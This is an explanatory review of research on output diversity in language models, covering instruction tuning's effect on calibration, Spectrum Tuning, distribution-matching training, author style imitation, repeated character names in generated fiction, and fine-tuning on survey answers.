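To measure it, the researchers turned data from more than 40 sources into more than 90 tasks. Many use different people's answers to the same questions, for example in opinion surveys. Others use interchangeable texts, such as poems in one format, or random draws from a numerical distribution.

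For each task, the model reads a description and then a series of outputs from the same source. Before each output, it assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the researchers score these probabilities with the loss, the same logarithmic penalty used in training. A model that learns quickly from the earlier outputs will have a low average loss. For multiple-choice tasks, the researchers also count how often the model's top answer is correct.

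### Good guesses, too much confidence

They tested three base models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B) and the instruction-tuned versions their developers released as assistants. They tried three prompt formats with each instruction-tuned model and counted only its best result. Even so, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what assistants learn in training. On free-text tasks, instruction tuning increased the loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and reduced it in 2.

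The same experiment had a different result on eight ordinary tests of ability, where instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So these models could still use examples as reminders.

The number game is an example of the problem. The models read one player's earlier answers and predicted whether that player would accept the next number.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | Loss, base | Loss, instruction-tuned |
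|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.3% | 65.6% | 0.71 | 1.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.8% | 71.0% | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 67.5% | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The assistant versions of Gemma and Qwen were overconfident, so their loss was far higher than the 0.69 or so that a model would get by always giving "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each. Judged by accuracy alone, instruction tuning looks harmless or even helpful here. But models with the same accuracy can have very different losses. A model that is right two-thirds of the time and always 67% sure has a loss of about 0.64. If it is right just as often but always 99% sure, its loss is about 1.54, because each confident mistake adds so much to it.

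A separate measure of calibration supports this explanation. On the number game, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right grew from 3 percentage points to 16 for Gemma and from 3 to 11 for Qwen. It shrank slightly for Llama, the model that instruction tuning harmed least throughout the study.

Sorensen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning makes some outputs so likely that a few examples can't override the tendency. They also mention too much training on questions with one correct answer as a possible cause, but they didn't test either explanation. If the first is right, twenty of the manager's replies may barely change how a model writes a polite customer email.

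### Training on shuffled draws

Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of supervised fine-tuning that starts from a base model. Each training sequence begins with a description of a source, such as one person's survey answers, followed by many outputs from that source in random order, each with its question if there is one. The loss counts only the outputs, not the description or the questions. In a fifth of the sequences, the researchers leave out the description and don't count the first output, since the model would have nothing to base a prediction on. They go through the data only once because, with repeated passes, the model could start to memorize particular outputs instead of learning how they vary.

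Suppose a model is trained on emails from many managers. Half write only short replies, and the other half write short and long ones equally often. Before the first reply, the model's only input is the description, which doesn't identify the kind of manager. The prediction with the lowest average loss is therefore 75% short and 25% long. Ruling out long replies would produce a very high loss whenever one appeared, so the model has to begin by covering the whole range.

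After three short replies, the manager is probably one of those who never write long ones, and the probability that the next reply will be short rises to about 94%. A single long reply would rule that out and lower the probability to 50%. The calculation is the same as in the number game, except that nobody gives the model a list of hypotheses. It has to learn from thousands of sources what kinds of variation are common.

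Training this way also teaches the model how to interpret examples when a prompt doesn't specify how they were chosen, as is normally the case. The outputs in each training sequence come from a single source in random order, so the model learns to treat examples roughly as random draws. This assumption works if a manager picks replies at random from her archive. But if she picks the shortest and longest acceptable replies to show the model the limits, it might write mostly very short or very long ones.

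The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by counting distinct valid outputs on 22 requests that have many correct answers. Each model answered every request 100 times. The prompt contained a description of the task, three examples, or both.

| Distinct valid outputs per 100 (average) | Description | Three examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
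| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning, loss on first output only | 37.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Spectrum Tuning, loss on last output only | 17.1 | 35.4 | 39.6 |

Counting only the first output left the models just as good at working from a description but made them worse at using examples. Counting only the last output made them much worse when they had no examples. Both results fit the idea that models learn coverage from the first prediction and updating from the later ones.

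### Where it only matched the base model

In the same test, base models failed mainly because most of their outputs were invalid unless they had examples to copy the format from. Instruction-tuned models wrote valid outputs more than 70% of the time but kept repeating themselves. Gemma and Qwen averaged only five or six distinct valid answers per hundred when prompted with a description. Spectrum Tuning mostly avoided both problems. But the count treats any two non-identical strings as distinct, so some of the variety could be in trivial details.

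The evidence that Spectrum Tuning improves steering is weaker. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, it had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons, but accuracy improved in only 3 and fell in 2. On free-text tasks, it matched the base model in 28 of 33 comparisons and beat it in 4. So it mostly preserved an ability that base models already have and ordinary post-training damages. It had the best calibration of the three versions in 9 of 15 cases. On the number game, it reduced the loss to between 0.62 and 0.64 for all three models, with about 70% accuracy.

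Sorensen and colleagues also asked people to judge Gemma's answers to open-ended chat requests. On one set of 100 prompts, the model trained with Spectrum Tuning gave a greater number of distinct, acceptable answers than either the base model or the assistant. On another set, it did about as well as the base model, partly because it often ignored requirements such as "in five words". The tuned models scored below the instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, so they would be poor replacements for an assistant. None had more than 14 billion parameters, and the effect on much larger models is unknown.

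### One model to draft and another to revise

Base models produce more varied outputs and assistants make fewer mistakes, so a developer could use both. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) does this to create training data. A base model gets three examples and writes each draft independently. An instruction-tuned model then revises each draft separately, with instructions to keep its concept while making it more realistic or correcting its errors, so the ideas come from the base model.

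Given three examples each, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B wrote 500 messages for a collection of online newsgroups with 20 topics. The base model covered 19 of the topics and the instruction-tuned model 14. The base model's grade-school math problems were also less alike, with an average similarity of 0.31 compared with 0.42, where 1 would mean identical in meaning. It did worse on coding questions, where it kept copying phrases from the examples, so base models can evidently stay too close to their examples as well.

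The team then fine-tuned a small model on sets of 1,000 generated math problems and tested it on real ones. It solved 17.8% after training on the instruction-tuned model's problems and 22.4% after training on the base model's, even though the base model's contained more errors. The figure rose to 29.8% when the instruction-tuned Llama revised the base model's drafts, and to 35.8% when GPT-4o revised them. Training on problems that GPT-4o wrote by itself gave only 22.4%.

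People don't notice the narrowing when they read outputs one at a time, and a finding about quality helps explain why. Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-4o one generated item among three real ones and asked it to find the worst. Random guessing would miss the generated item 75% of the time. In some cases GPT-4o missed it more often, presumably because the generated items were so typical that the unusual real ones looked worse. A manager who reviews drafts individually could easily make the same mistake and conclude that her most typical replies are her best.

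BARE requires access to a base model, which many companies don't offer. It also depends on the assistant revising lightly, since heavy rewriting could turn odd drafts back into ordinary ones.

### Asking for a distribution in words

A manager who knows exactly how outputs should vary could skip the examples and write "make half of the replies short and half long". Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) show in *Sample What You Say* that a model can understand such a request and still not carry it out. They told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small assistant, that a biased coin lands on heads with a probability of 0.005, and asked it to flip the coin once. It gave "heads" a probability of 0.678.

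For five common kinds of distribution, including this one, the model could name the distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the error. The model's probabilities were already wrong before the software picked any tokens. Even using the right answer to choose the best temperature for each distribution removed only 19% of the error on unfamiliar kinds. Four larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, did no better, and Arabi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same mismatch in frontier models.

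The small model was trained with reinforcement learning, which normally rewards each answer on its own, but a single "heads" is neither right nor wrong. Giving a whole group of answers the same score doesn't help either, because the standard method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Every answer then ends up at zero, and the model learns nothing.

Their solution is to reward an answer for being rarer in its group than it should be. If answer *i* in a group is the outcome $x_i$, its reward is

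$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

where *q* is the probability stated in the prompt and $\hat p_{-i}$ is the outcome's share among the other answers in the group. Suppose the prompt asks for long replies 20% of the time, but 70% of the others are long. A long reply gets 2 × (0.2 − 0.7) = −1, and a short one gets 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = +1. As the shares approach the request, the rewards shrink toward zero.

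Training reduced the probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still eight times too high. On five kinds of distribution that the model hadn't trained on, it removed 36% of the error, with almost no change in general ability. Ordinary supervised training toward the stated probabilities removed 31% and lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 10 points. Arabi and colleagues hadn't tuned that method to protect the model's other abilities, so the comparison is a bit unfair to supervised training.

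They also tried rewarding variety alone, but this made sampling worse than no training at all. With the coin, for example, an accurate sampler would say "tails" nearly every time, so a model that mixes heads and tails more evenly makes the opposite error of varying too much (over-dispersion). Some over-dispersion remained even after the successful training. On the hardest targets, the standard deviation of the model's answers was typically 7 to 15 times what it should have been.

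### Showing draws or stating the range

Ten random draws from that coin would contain no heads 95% of the time, so a model given only the draws could reasonably infer that heads never comes up. A written description can include the exact probability, so it specifies the distribution more precisely than samples do, provided that someone can name the outcomes and the model can follow the instruction.

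Instruction-tuned models produced an average of 11.7 distinct valid outputs when given a description and 21.5 when given three examples. Most of their outputs from the description were already valid, so at least part of the increase must have come from greater variety. Examples therefore don't always make a model's outputs narrower. But adding the description to the examples brought no further gain, and base models produced far more distinct outputs from the same three examples.

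Arabi and colleagues compared the approaches more directly, on tasks such as drawing a colored ball from an urn or answering as a random person from a given country would. In this comparison, every prompt stated the probabilities. The researchers also tried adding ten draws from the right distribution to the prompt, as well as verbalized sampling, in which the model lists possible answers with their probabilities. The better of these two methods still left much more error than training did. Training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts for these tasks and 61% to 72% on an unfamiliar task about book preferences. It removed 56% to 69% when the prompts omitted the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for instance by counting the balls in the urn.

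So the form of the request may matter less than whether the model has practiced matching a distribution. Spectrum Tuning also suggests this, since its models did well from descriptions as well as examples. However, all of Arabi and colleagues' tasks have a limited set of outcomes that a program can count. "Half short, half long" is easy to put in that form, but a user still needs examples to ask for replies "as varied in tone as these twenty." Arabi and colleagues suggest extending their method to free text by using example responses to represent the target, but they haven't tried it.

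### What the official guides recommend

AI developers' advice on examples is short and mostly concerns accuracy and format. Anthropic's current guide recommends "a few" examples that are relevant to the task and diverse enough to cover edge cases. A version from June 2026 suggested three to five, and the older *Multishot prompting* added that more examples mean better performance. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* suggests "a handful" covering a diverse range of inputs. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* also recommends varied examples, but suggests experimenting with the number because too many can make a model overfit, or stick too closely to them. It says clear instructions must accompany the examples so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

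Google Cloud's own illustration seems to contain one of these patterns. It turns a phone's specifications into a list of labeled fields and uses an example to show that the labels should be lowercase. The labels in the sample output are lowercase, but there is also a new field for the product's name, which was in the example but not in the instructions.

Decent evidence supports the advice to vary the examples, with some exceptions. Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, compared several ways of choosing examples for a given question. With four examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified 94.1% of film reviews correctly when shown the examples most similar to the new review, and 91.5% when shown examples from a deliberately varied pool. On a reading test, the varied pool gave the better score, 75.7% against 73.5%.

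The largest differences were in writing database queries about geography, a task the model didn't already know how to do. Balancing similarity to the question with variety gave 71% accuracy, similarity alone 63%, and random examples 12.5%. Variety apparently helps only as long as the examples still resemble the question. The right number of examples also depends on the task. Going from four to eight raised the best score on the geography queries to 79% but changed the score on grade-school math by less than a percentage point.

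These experiments measured correct answers, so they can't show whether varied examples lead to varied outputs. Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving GPT-4o a different random set of examples for each call. The average similarity between its emails fell from 0.57 to 0.51, but the similarity between its math problems rose from 0.43 to 0.46. Asking for several different items in a single response produced more variety in both.

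The guides also recommend variety that shows how the answer should depend on the input. OpenAI's illustration, for example, has three product reviews, each with a different label. It doesn't show that one input can have several good answers. To show that, the manager would have to include both a short and a long reply to the same customer. If she instead picked examples at random from her archive, three would be too few. Half of her approved replies are long, so there is a one-in-four chance that the three would be all short or all long. With five examples, the chance is one in sixteen.

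OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to the company's newer models, relies on written instructions and gives no advice on how many examples to include. It says that GPT-6 Astra may repeat the same phrases across sessions, and offers a list of stock phrases to ban as a remedy.

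## Imitating an author from a few writing samples

People also put examples in a prompt to get text that sounds like a particular person, often themselves. The model has to find what stays the same across that person's writing and let the rest vary as it should. According to *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), earlier research on "style transfer" usually had the simpler goal of changing one attribute of a text, such as its formality or sentiment, while keeping the content.

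### A letter to the bank

Suppose Nora gives a model five things she has written. Three are letters to her sister, with sentences that average 7, 8 and 9 words. The other two are reviews of restaurants she hated, with sentences that average 22 and 26 words. Now she wants the model to write a letter to her bank in her style. How long should its sentences be?

The five samples fit several explanations of why Nora's sentences vary in length. If she writes short sentences in letters and long ones in reviews, the sentences in her letter to the bank should be about 8 words long. If she writes short sentences to people she knows and long ones to strangers, 24 words is a better guess. If her sentences get longer when she is annoyed, the right length depends on what the bank has done.

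According to *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad distinguish a writer's style from register, which is how language varies with the situation.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, describe a similar problem with two probability distributions. One, $C_a(c)$, is how often author *a* writes about content *c*. The other, $S_a(t\mid c)$, is how likely the author is to express that content as text *t*. Anyone who collects the author's writing sees only a mixture of the two:

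$$T_a(t)=\sum_c C_a(c)\,S_a(t\mid c)$$

For Nora, *c* would also have to include her reader and her mood. To write to the bank, the model needs $S_a$ for a value of *c* that doesn't appear in any of her samples.

The samples contain even less information about how much she varies within one situation. For two reviews that average 22 and 26 words, the usual estimate of the standard deviation is about 2.8 words. If these averages follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 1.3 to 90 words, so a model has to rely almost entirely on what it knows about other people's reviews.

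Turning the samples into a written profile first can make the variation explicit. The profile in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) has an entry for how a user's style changes between types of task. But a profile of Nora based only on these five samples couldn't establish how she writes to banks.

Matching Nora's average is also much easier than matching her variation. Suppose half of her texts are letters with 8-word sentences and half are reviews with 24-word sentences. A model that always writes 16-word sentences matches her average but none of her variation. A model that picks 8 or 24 at random for each text matches her average and her overall spread, but half of its letters have sentences as long as those in her reviews. To write like Nora, a model has to use 8-word sentences in letters and 24-word sentences in reviews. A test can detect the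 difference only if it covers many texts and accounts for the purpose of each.

### Four hundred ordinary writers

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well models imitate people who aren't famous in *Catch Me If You Can?*. Their 400 authors were 150 writers of emails from the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. Each prompt contained five randomly chosen texts by one author and a summary of a sixth, which the model had to write in the author's style. Four of the six models also did the task with only the summary, which shows how much the samples added.

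The researchers scored the imitations in four ways. One program listed the five most likely authors for each imitation, which passed if the imitated author was on the list. A second program predicted whether the imitation and the original text had the same author. A third measure compared the imitation's vocabulary and grammar with the author's usual habits. Finally, the commercial detector GPTZero predicted whether a human had written the imitation.

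These are the first program's results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with its results for the authors' real texts:

| Genre | Summary only | Summary and five samples | Real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |
| Online forums | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |

The samples added less than five percentage points on news, where the imitations seemed most successful. Journalists tend to cover their own subjects, so the summary alone is often enough to identify who wrote an article. The samples helped most with emails. Even with samples, imitations of blog and forum posts fell far short of the real texts.

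The second program accepted 97% of Gemini's news articles and 96% of its emails, but only 66% of its forum posts and 21% of its blog posts. GPTZero classified 54% of Gemini's emails as human and about a fifth of its texts in the other genres. GPT-4o did much worse on this test, though GPTZero may just be better at recognizing OpenAI's models.

The researchers then changed how they chose the samples. They used a smaller set of texts for this test and averaged the results of three models. When all five samples had the same topic as the new text, the first program's success rate at listing the right author fell from 69% to 36% for emails, from 44% to 22% for blogs and from 35% to 17% for forum posts. Wang, Tripto and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic hide the author's variety, as five letters to Nora's sister would. But the measure of vocabulary and grammar changed by less than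 three points, so it isn't clear that the imitations lost much of the author's style.

Matching the samples to the new text's length had almost the opposite effect. The first program's results changed by about two points at most, but the share of imitations closer to their own author's habits than to anyone else's fell from 72% to 61% for emails and from 72% to 57% for forum posts.

Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference on any measure, perhaps because post-training makes a model's own habits hard to override.

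### Copying the samples

Gupta and Ishihara ran a similar test with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2. They gave each model three product reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if its measured style was close enough to the samples to pass as the same person's.

Gemini succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. The other three models never succeeded. Much of Gemini's success came from copying. Even when the prompt forbade it, Gemini's reviews contained 690 exact matches with sentences in the samples. When the researchers divided each person's six real reviews into two groups and compared them, they found only 58 such matches in total.

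Most of the other models made the opposite mistake and reused fewer of a reviewer's phrases than the reviewer did. A reviewer who writes "And THAT is all that matters to me" in one review may well write it in the next, so a ban on copying can remove part of their style.

The 100 reviewers Gupta and Ishihara chose should have been easy to imitate, because they had the most consistent style out of 2,144. That selection would exclude anyone like Nora. Even within this group, five of the six models did worse on the less consistent reviewers. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. This makes sense if the models mainly pick up an author's average style, because an average describes a consistent author well, even an unusual one.

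### The right average with the wrong spread

Many tests of imitation can't detect a lack of variation. For example, Wang, Tripto and colleagues measured how far a text's vocabulary and grammar were from the author's average, so a text exactly at the average gets a perfect score. A model that wrote only such texts would score better than the author, whose own texts vary around the average.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human texts and asked them to continue. The researchers scored the continuations on six dimensions, such as how narrative they were, and compared them with what the human authors had written next. Because people's style also changes within a text (the later parts of the English texts, for example, were less conversational than the beginnings), they measured each model's average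 shift relative to the differences between the two parts of the human texts.

By this measure, the base version of Llama 3.1 stayed about as close to the original style in English as the human authors did. Most models moved toward more informational and explicit prose. In Czech, the best model did about as badly as the worst ones in English. Changing the temperature had no systematic effect in either language, so sampling more randomly doesn't seem to restore an author's style.

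A model's average shift in style can be small even when it gets individual texts wrong. If it makes a chatty memoir too stiff and a stiff report too chatty by the same amount, the errors cancel out in the average, even though the two texts are now more alike. Plots of individual texts can reveal such problems. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of them clustered at nearly the same level of informational style.

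Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, measured variation directly. Seven open-weight assistants wrote news reports, stories, how-to articles, introductions to research papers and everyday conversations. The researchers counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in every text and added up the variances of those counts. The models generally varied less than people in every register except conversation, where they varied more. Two models were within the human range for research paper introductions.

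The conversation result is an example of over-dispersion, but some of it may come from the calculation. Nieth and colleagues scaled each feature by how much it varies in human texts. People rarely use constructions like "the man to whom I spoke" in casual conversation, so a model that uses them occasionally can add a lot to the total. All seven models used this construction more than people did.

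Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually had little effect, and no model matched the human distribution in any register. But these comparisons used texts by many people, and one author probably varies less than a group does. A model could therefore vary less than people in general and still vary more than the author it is imitating.

### Too many characters called Leo

Post-trained models also write more uniform fiction than people do. In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), their stories had 0.73 times the variance of human stories in simple features such as comma use and word length. A novelist's sample chapters show what sort of character names the author likes, but a new story needs new names, and a model may fall back on the ones it uses most often.

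Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. The stories weren't imitations of particular authors, so they show which names the models choose by default. The researchers calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If $c_i$ of the *N* characters have name *i*, that chance is

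$$\sum_i \frac{c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If three of ten characters are called Leo and the other seven all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 6/90, or 6.7%. The models averaged 7.3%, and a model's most common name typically accounted for more than a fifth of its characters. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of children in French birth records.

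A model that handles each request separately can't detect this repetition, and telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Banning each model's 20 most common names lowered the chance of a match to about 1.6%, but most of the remaining matches came from other names the models began to repeat, such as Hemlock for Gemma 3 27B. The ban also made the names less realistic, because the models started inventing them. In the English stories, the share of names found in official records fell from 52% to 20%.

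The researchers' own method reduced matches to 0.4%, with 44% of the English names still in the records. The model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names and a probability for each. A program picks a likely set whose names haven't come up too often in earlier stories. Asking for several sets with probabilities reduced matches by 89% even without a record of earlier names, and adding the record brought the reduction to 95%.

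### Training on an author's complete works

A few samples can't show an author's full range, though their complete works might. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write.

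For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They split the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to write each excerpt from its description. This gave the model many pairs of *c* and *t*, from which it could learn how the author's writing changes with the content.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. An odds ratio above 1 means readers favored the AI passage, and the percentages show roughly how often they chose it.

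| Readers and question | 20 excerpts in the prompt | Fine-tuned on complete works |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios seem more dramatic than the percentages because, in this analysis, they are roughly the square of the ordinary odds. Fine-tuning still reversed the experts' preferences.

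Fine-tuning may have helped mostly by removing the model's own habits. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and Chakrabarty and colleagues link the reversal in readers' preferences to the loss of AI quirks such as clichés. The amount of text available for an author had almost no relation to those preferences. If readers were responding to how well the model knew the author's full range, more text would probably have helped, though even the smallest collection may have been large enough.

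Reader preference also doesn't measure how much a model's passages vary. Each fine-tuned model supplied only one passage, so a model that opened every passage with rain on a window could have done just as well.

Wang, Lau and colleagues compared passages in the same author's style with one another, using 30 literary authors. They tested GPT-4 with a prompt and a model fine-tuned directly on the authors' books. The fine-tuned model sounded more like the authors, scoring 53 out of 100 on a measure of whether classifiers attribute a passage to the right author, compared with 24 for GPT-4. But it also copied more from the books, with an overlap of 40 on another 100-point scale, compared with 4 for GPT-4. It repeated itself more too, with an overlap of 37 among passages in the same author's style, compared with 27 for GPT-4.

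To reduce both problems, the researchers had a language model restate the training passages in neutral language. They trained a network on the restatements to find which directions in its internal activity mattered most for content, then blocked those directions while it learned from the original passages. The style score rose to 56.5, while overlap with the books fell to 27 and overlap among passages to 24. The researchers count less overlap as better, but authors repeat themselves, as the product reviewers did, so a faithful imitation should repeat itself about as much as its author does.

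## Fine-tuning on many human answers to the same question

In opinion surveys, interviewers ask thousands of people the same question and record every answer, so researchers know roughly how much the answers should vary. It's harder to say how much a novelist should repeat herself, because she never writes the same passage a thousand times. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned language models on answers from three opinion surveys. With enough training examples, the models' answers varied about as much as people's did. This is probably the best evidence that examples can teach a model how much to vary its answers, although it took far more than twenty examples.

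### How often two answers match

Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If *p(a)* is the share of people who give answer *a*, then

$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2$$

Suppose people give four answers to a question equally often. Their collision probability, the chance that two people picked at random give the same answer, is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If a model gives one of those answers 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, its collision probability is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.52. The collision ratio, *R*, is the model's collision probability divided by the people's, which is about 2.1 here. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion.

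Dividing one by the collision probability gives the number of equally common answers that would produce that probability. By this measure, the people's answers count as four and the model's as about 1.9, although the model can still give all four.

The ratio does not depend on which answers are common. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no, while a model answers no 90% of the time. Its ratio is 0.82/0.58, or about 1.4. Raising the temperature to about 2.6 would change its answers to 70% no and 30% yes. The ratio would then be exactly 1, but the model's split would be the reverse of the public's. No temperature can fix this, because temperature never changes which answer is most probable.

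### Why a small sample can push the spread either way

A model trained on a different random sample of answers will end up with slightly different probabilities. Skobelev and colleagues work out what the ratio should be on average over many such training runs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\text{variance}+\sum_a b(a)^2+2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)\Big]$$

Here *b(a)* is the bias for answer *a*, the model's average probability for it minus the true one.

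The variance term measures how much the probabilities differ from run to run. A program that simply copies the frequencies in its sample has variance but no bias. If the sample is six people's answers to the four-answer question, it can't be evenly split, because six isn't divisible by four. Every copy is therefore too concentrated, even though no answer has an advantage over many samples. For this program, the average ratio is 1 + (*k* − 1)/*n*, where *k* is the effective number of answers and *n* is the sample size. The ratio is 1.5 with six people and 1.03 with a hundred. If the manager's archive is half short and half long, and she draws twenty replies at random, it is 1.05, which is close enough to 1 that it hardly matters. Neural networks don't follow this formula, however, because what they learn from one question affects their answers to others.

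The second term, the squared bias, can also only raise the ratio. The third, which Skobelev and colleagues call alignment, can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to answers that are common among people, and it can outweigh the other two. The table shows this for two models that have zero variance because they are the same in every run.

| People's answers | Model's answers | Squared bias | Alignment | Gap in collision probability | *R* |
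|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.27 | 0 | +0.27 | 2.1 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.27 | −0.54 | −0.27 | 0.48 |

So a small sample can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on where the model started and what the people's answers look like. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) found in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning on small curated sets of instructions tends to narrow outputs, but the formula doesn't imply that it always will.

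### What a close fit guarantees

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence:

$$|C(q)-C(p)|\le\sqrt{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

In the first row of the table, the divergence is about 0.43 and its square root about 0.66, while the actual gap is 0.27. The limit is loose, but it shrinks to zero as the divergence does, and cross-entropy training reduces the divergence. So if a model fits people's answers almost perfectly, the variety of its own answers can't be badly wrong.

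The theorem doesn't specify how many examples are needed to reach that point. Its converse is false, since the model with yes and no swapped has no gap but a divergence of 0.34.

The theorem also guarantees very little for long answers, because the divergences at each token add up. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 1 over 100 tokens, and at that point the theorem allows any gap. Small errors in variety can also compound. Skobelev and colleagues imagine a text in which every step offers 100 equally likely continuations, and a program that has learned each step from 1,000 examples. At a single step, the program is about 1.1 times as likely as it should be to choose the same continuation twice. Over 50 steps, it is about 112 times as likely as it should be to write the same text twice.

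### Artificial languages

Their first experiment used two artificial languages in which they knew the exact probability of every next token. They trained 10,000 small networks on each language, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes, to measure all three terms of the formula.

For one language, the networks started with random weights and spread their probability far too evenly, with an average ratio of about 0.24. They were still over-dispersed after training on the smallest samples, but at most of the larger sizes they had switched to mode collapse, because variance and squared bias outweighed the alignment term. For the other language, the researchers first trained the networks to favor 32 common tokens, which gave them a ratio of about 5.2, and it was still about 4.5 after 500 training sequences. With more data, the ratios for both groups moved toward 1.

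### Three thousand survey answers

The second experiment used two United States surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and part of the World Values Survey, covering 22 countries. Each prompt describes a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then asks one survey question with lettered options. The approved output is the letter that one real respondent of that description chose. Respondents who fit the same description may have chosen different letters, so the same prompt can appear with several answers.

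The researchers fine-tuned four small assistants and compared them with people on about 34,000 combinations of a question and a demographic group, each with at least 60 respondents. These were the median ratios before fine-tuning:

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
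| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median was between 0.9 and 1.1 on every survey. With all the data (1.5 to 4.7 million examples per survey), the medians were between 0.99 and 1.02.

Each example is one person's answer to one question, so 3,000 is surprisingly few. The General Social Survey part had 376 questions, or about eight answers per question. More than 80% of the combinations tested can't have appeared in the training set. The models must have learned a good deal about how much people disagree from answers to other questions, or from people in other groups.

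Smaller training sets sometimes made results worse. Qwen3.5 2B's ratio on the General Social Survey was almost perfect at the start, rose to 2.22 early in the experiment, and recovered only as the training set grew. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on a few dozen approved outputs might get a similar result.

Qwen3.5 2B's perfect ratio before fine-tuning was also misleading, because the model gave the right amount of variety but many of the wrong answers. Total variation distance measures this error as the share of a model's answers that would have to change for its distribution to match people's. Before fine-tuning, the median distance was at least 32% for every model on every survey. After fine-tuning on all the data, it was between 6% and 11%. It generally kept falling as the training set grew into the millions, long after the ratio had settled near 1.

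The ratios stayed between 1.01 and 1.08 when the researchers compared the models only with respondents left out of training. Those respondents had answered the same questions, though, so this doesn't show that a model would get the spread of answers right on new questions.

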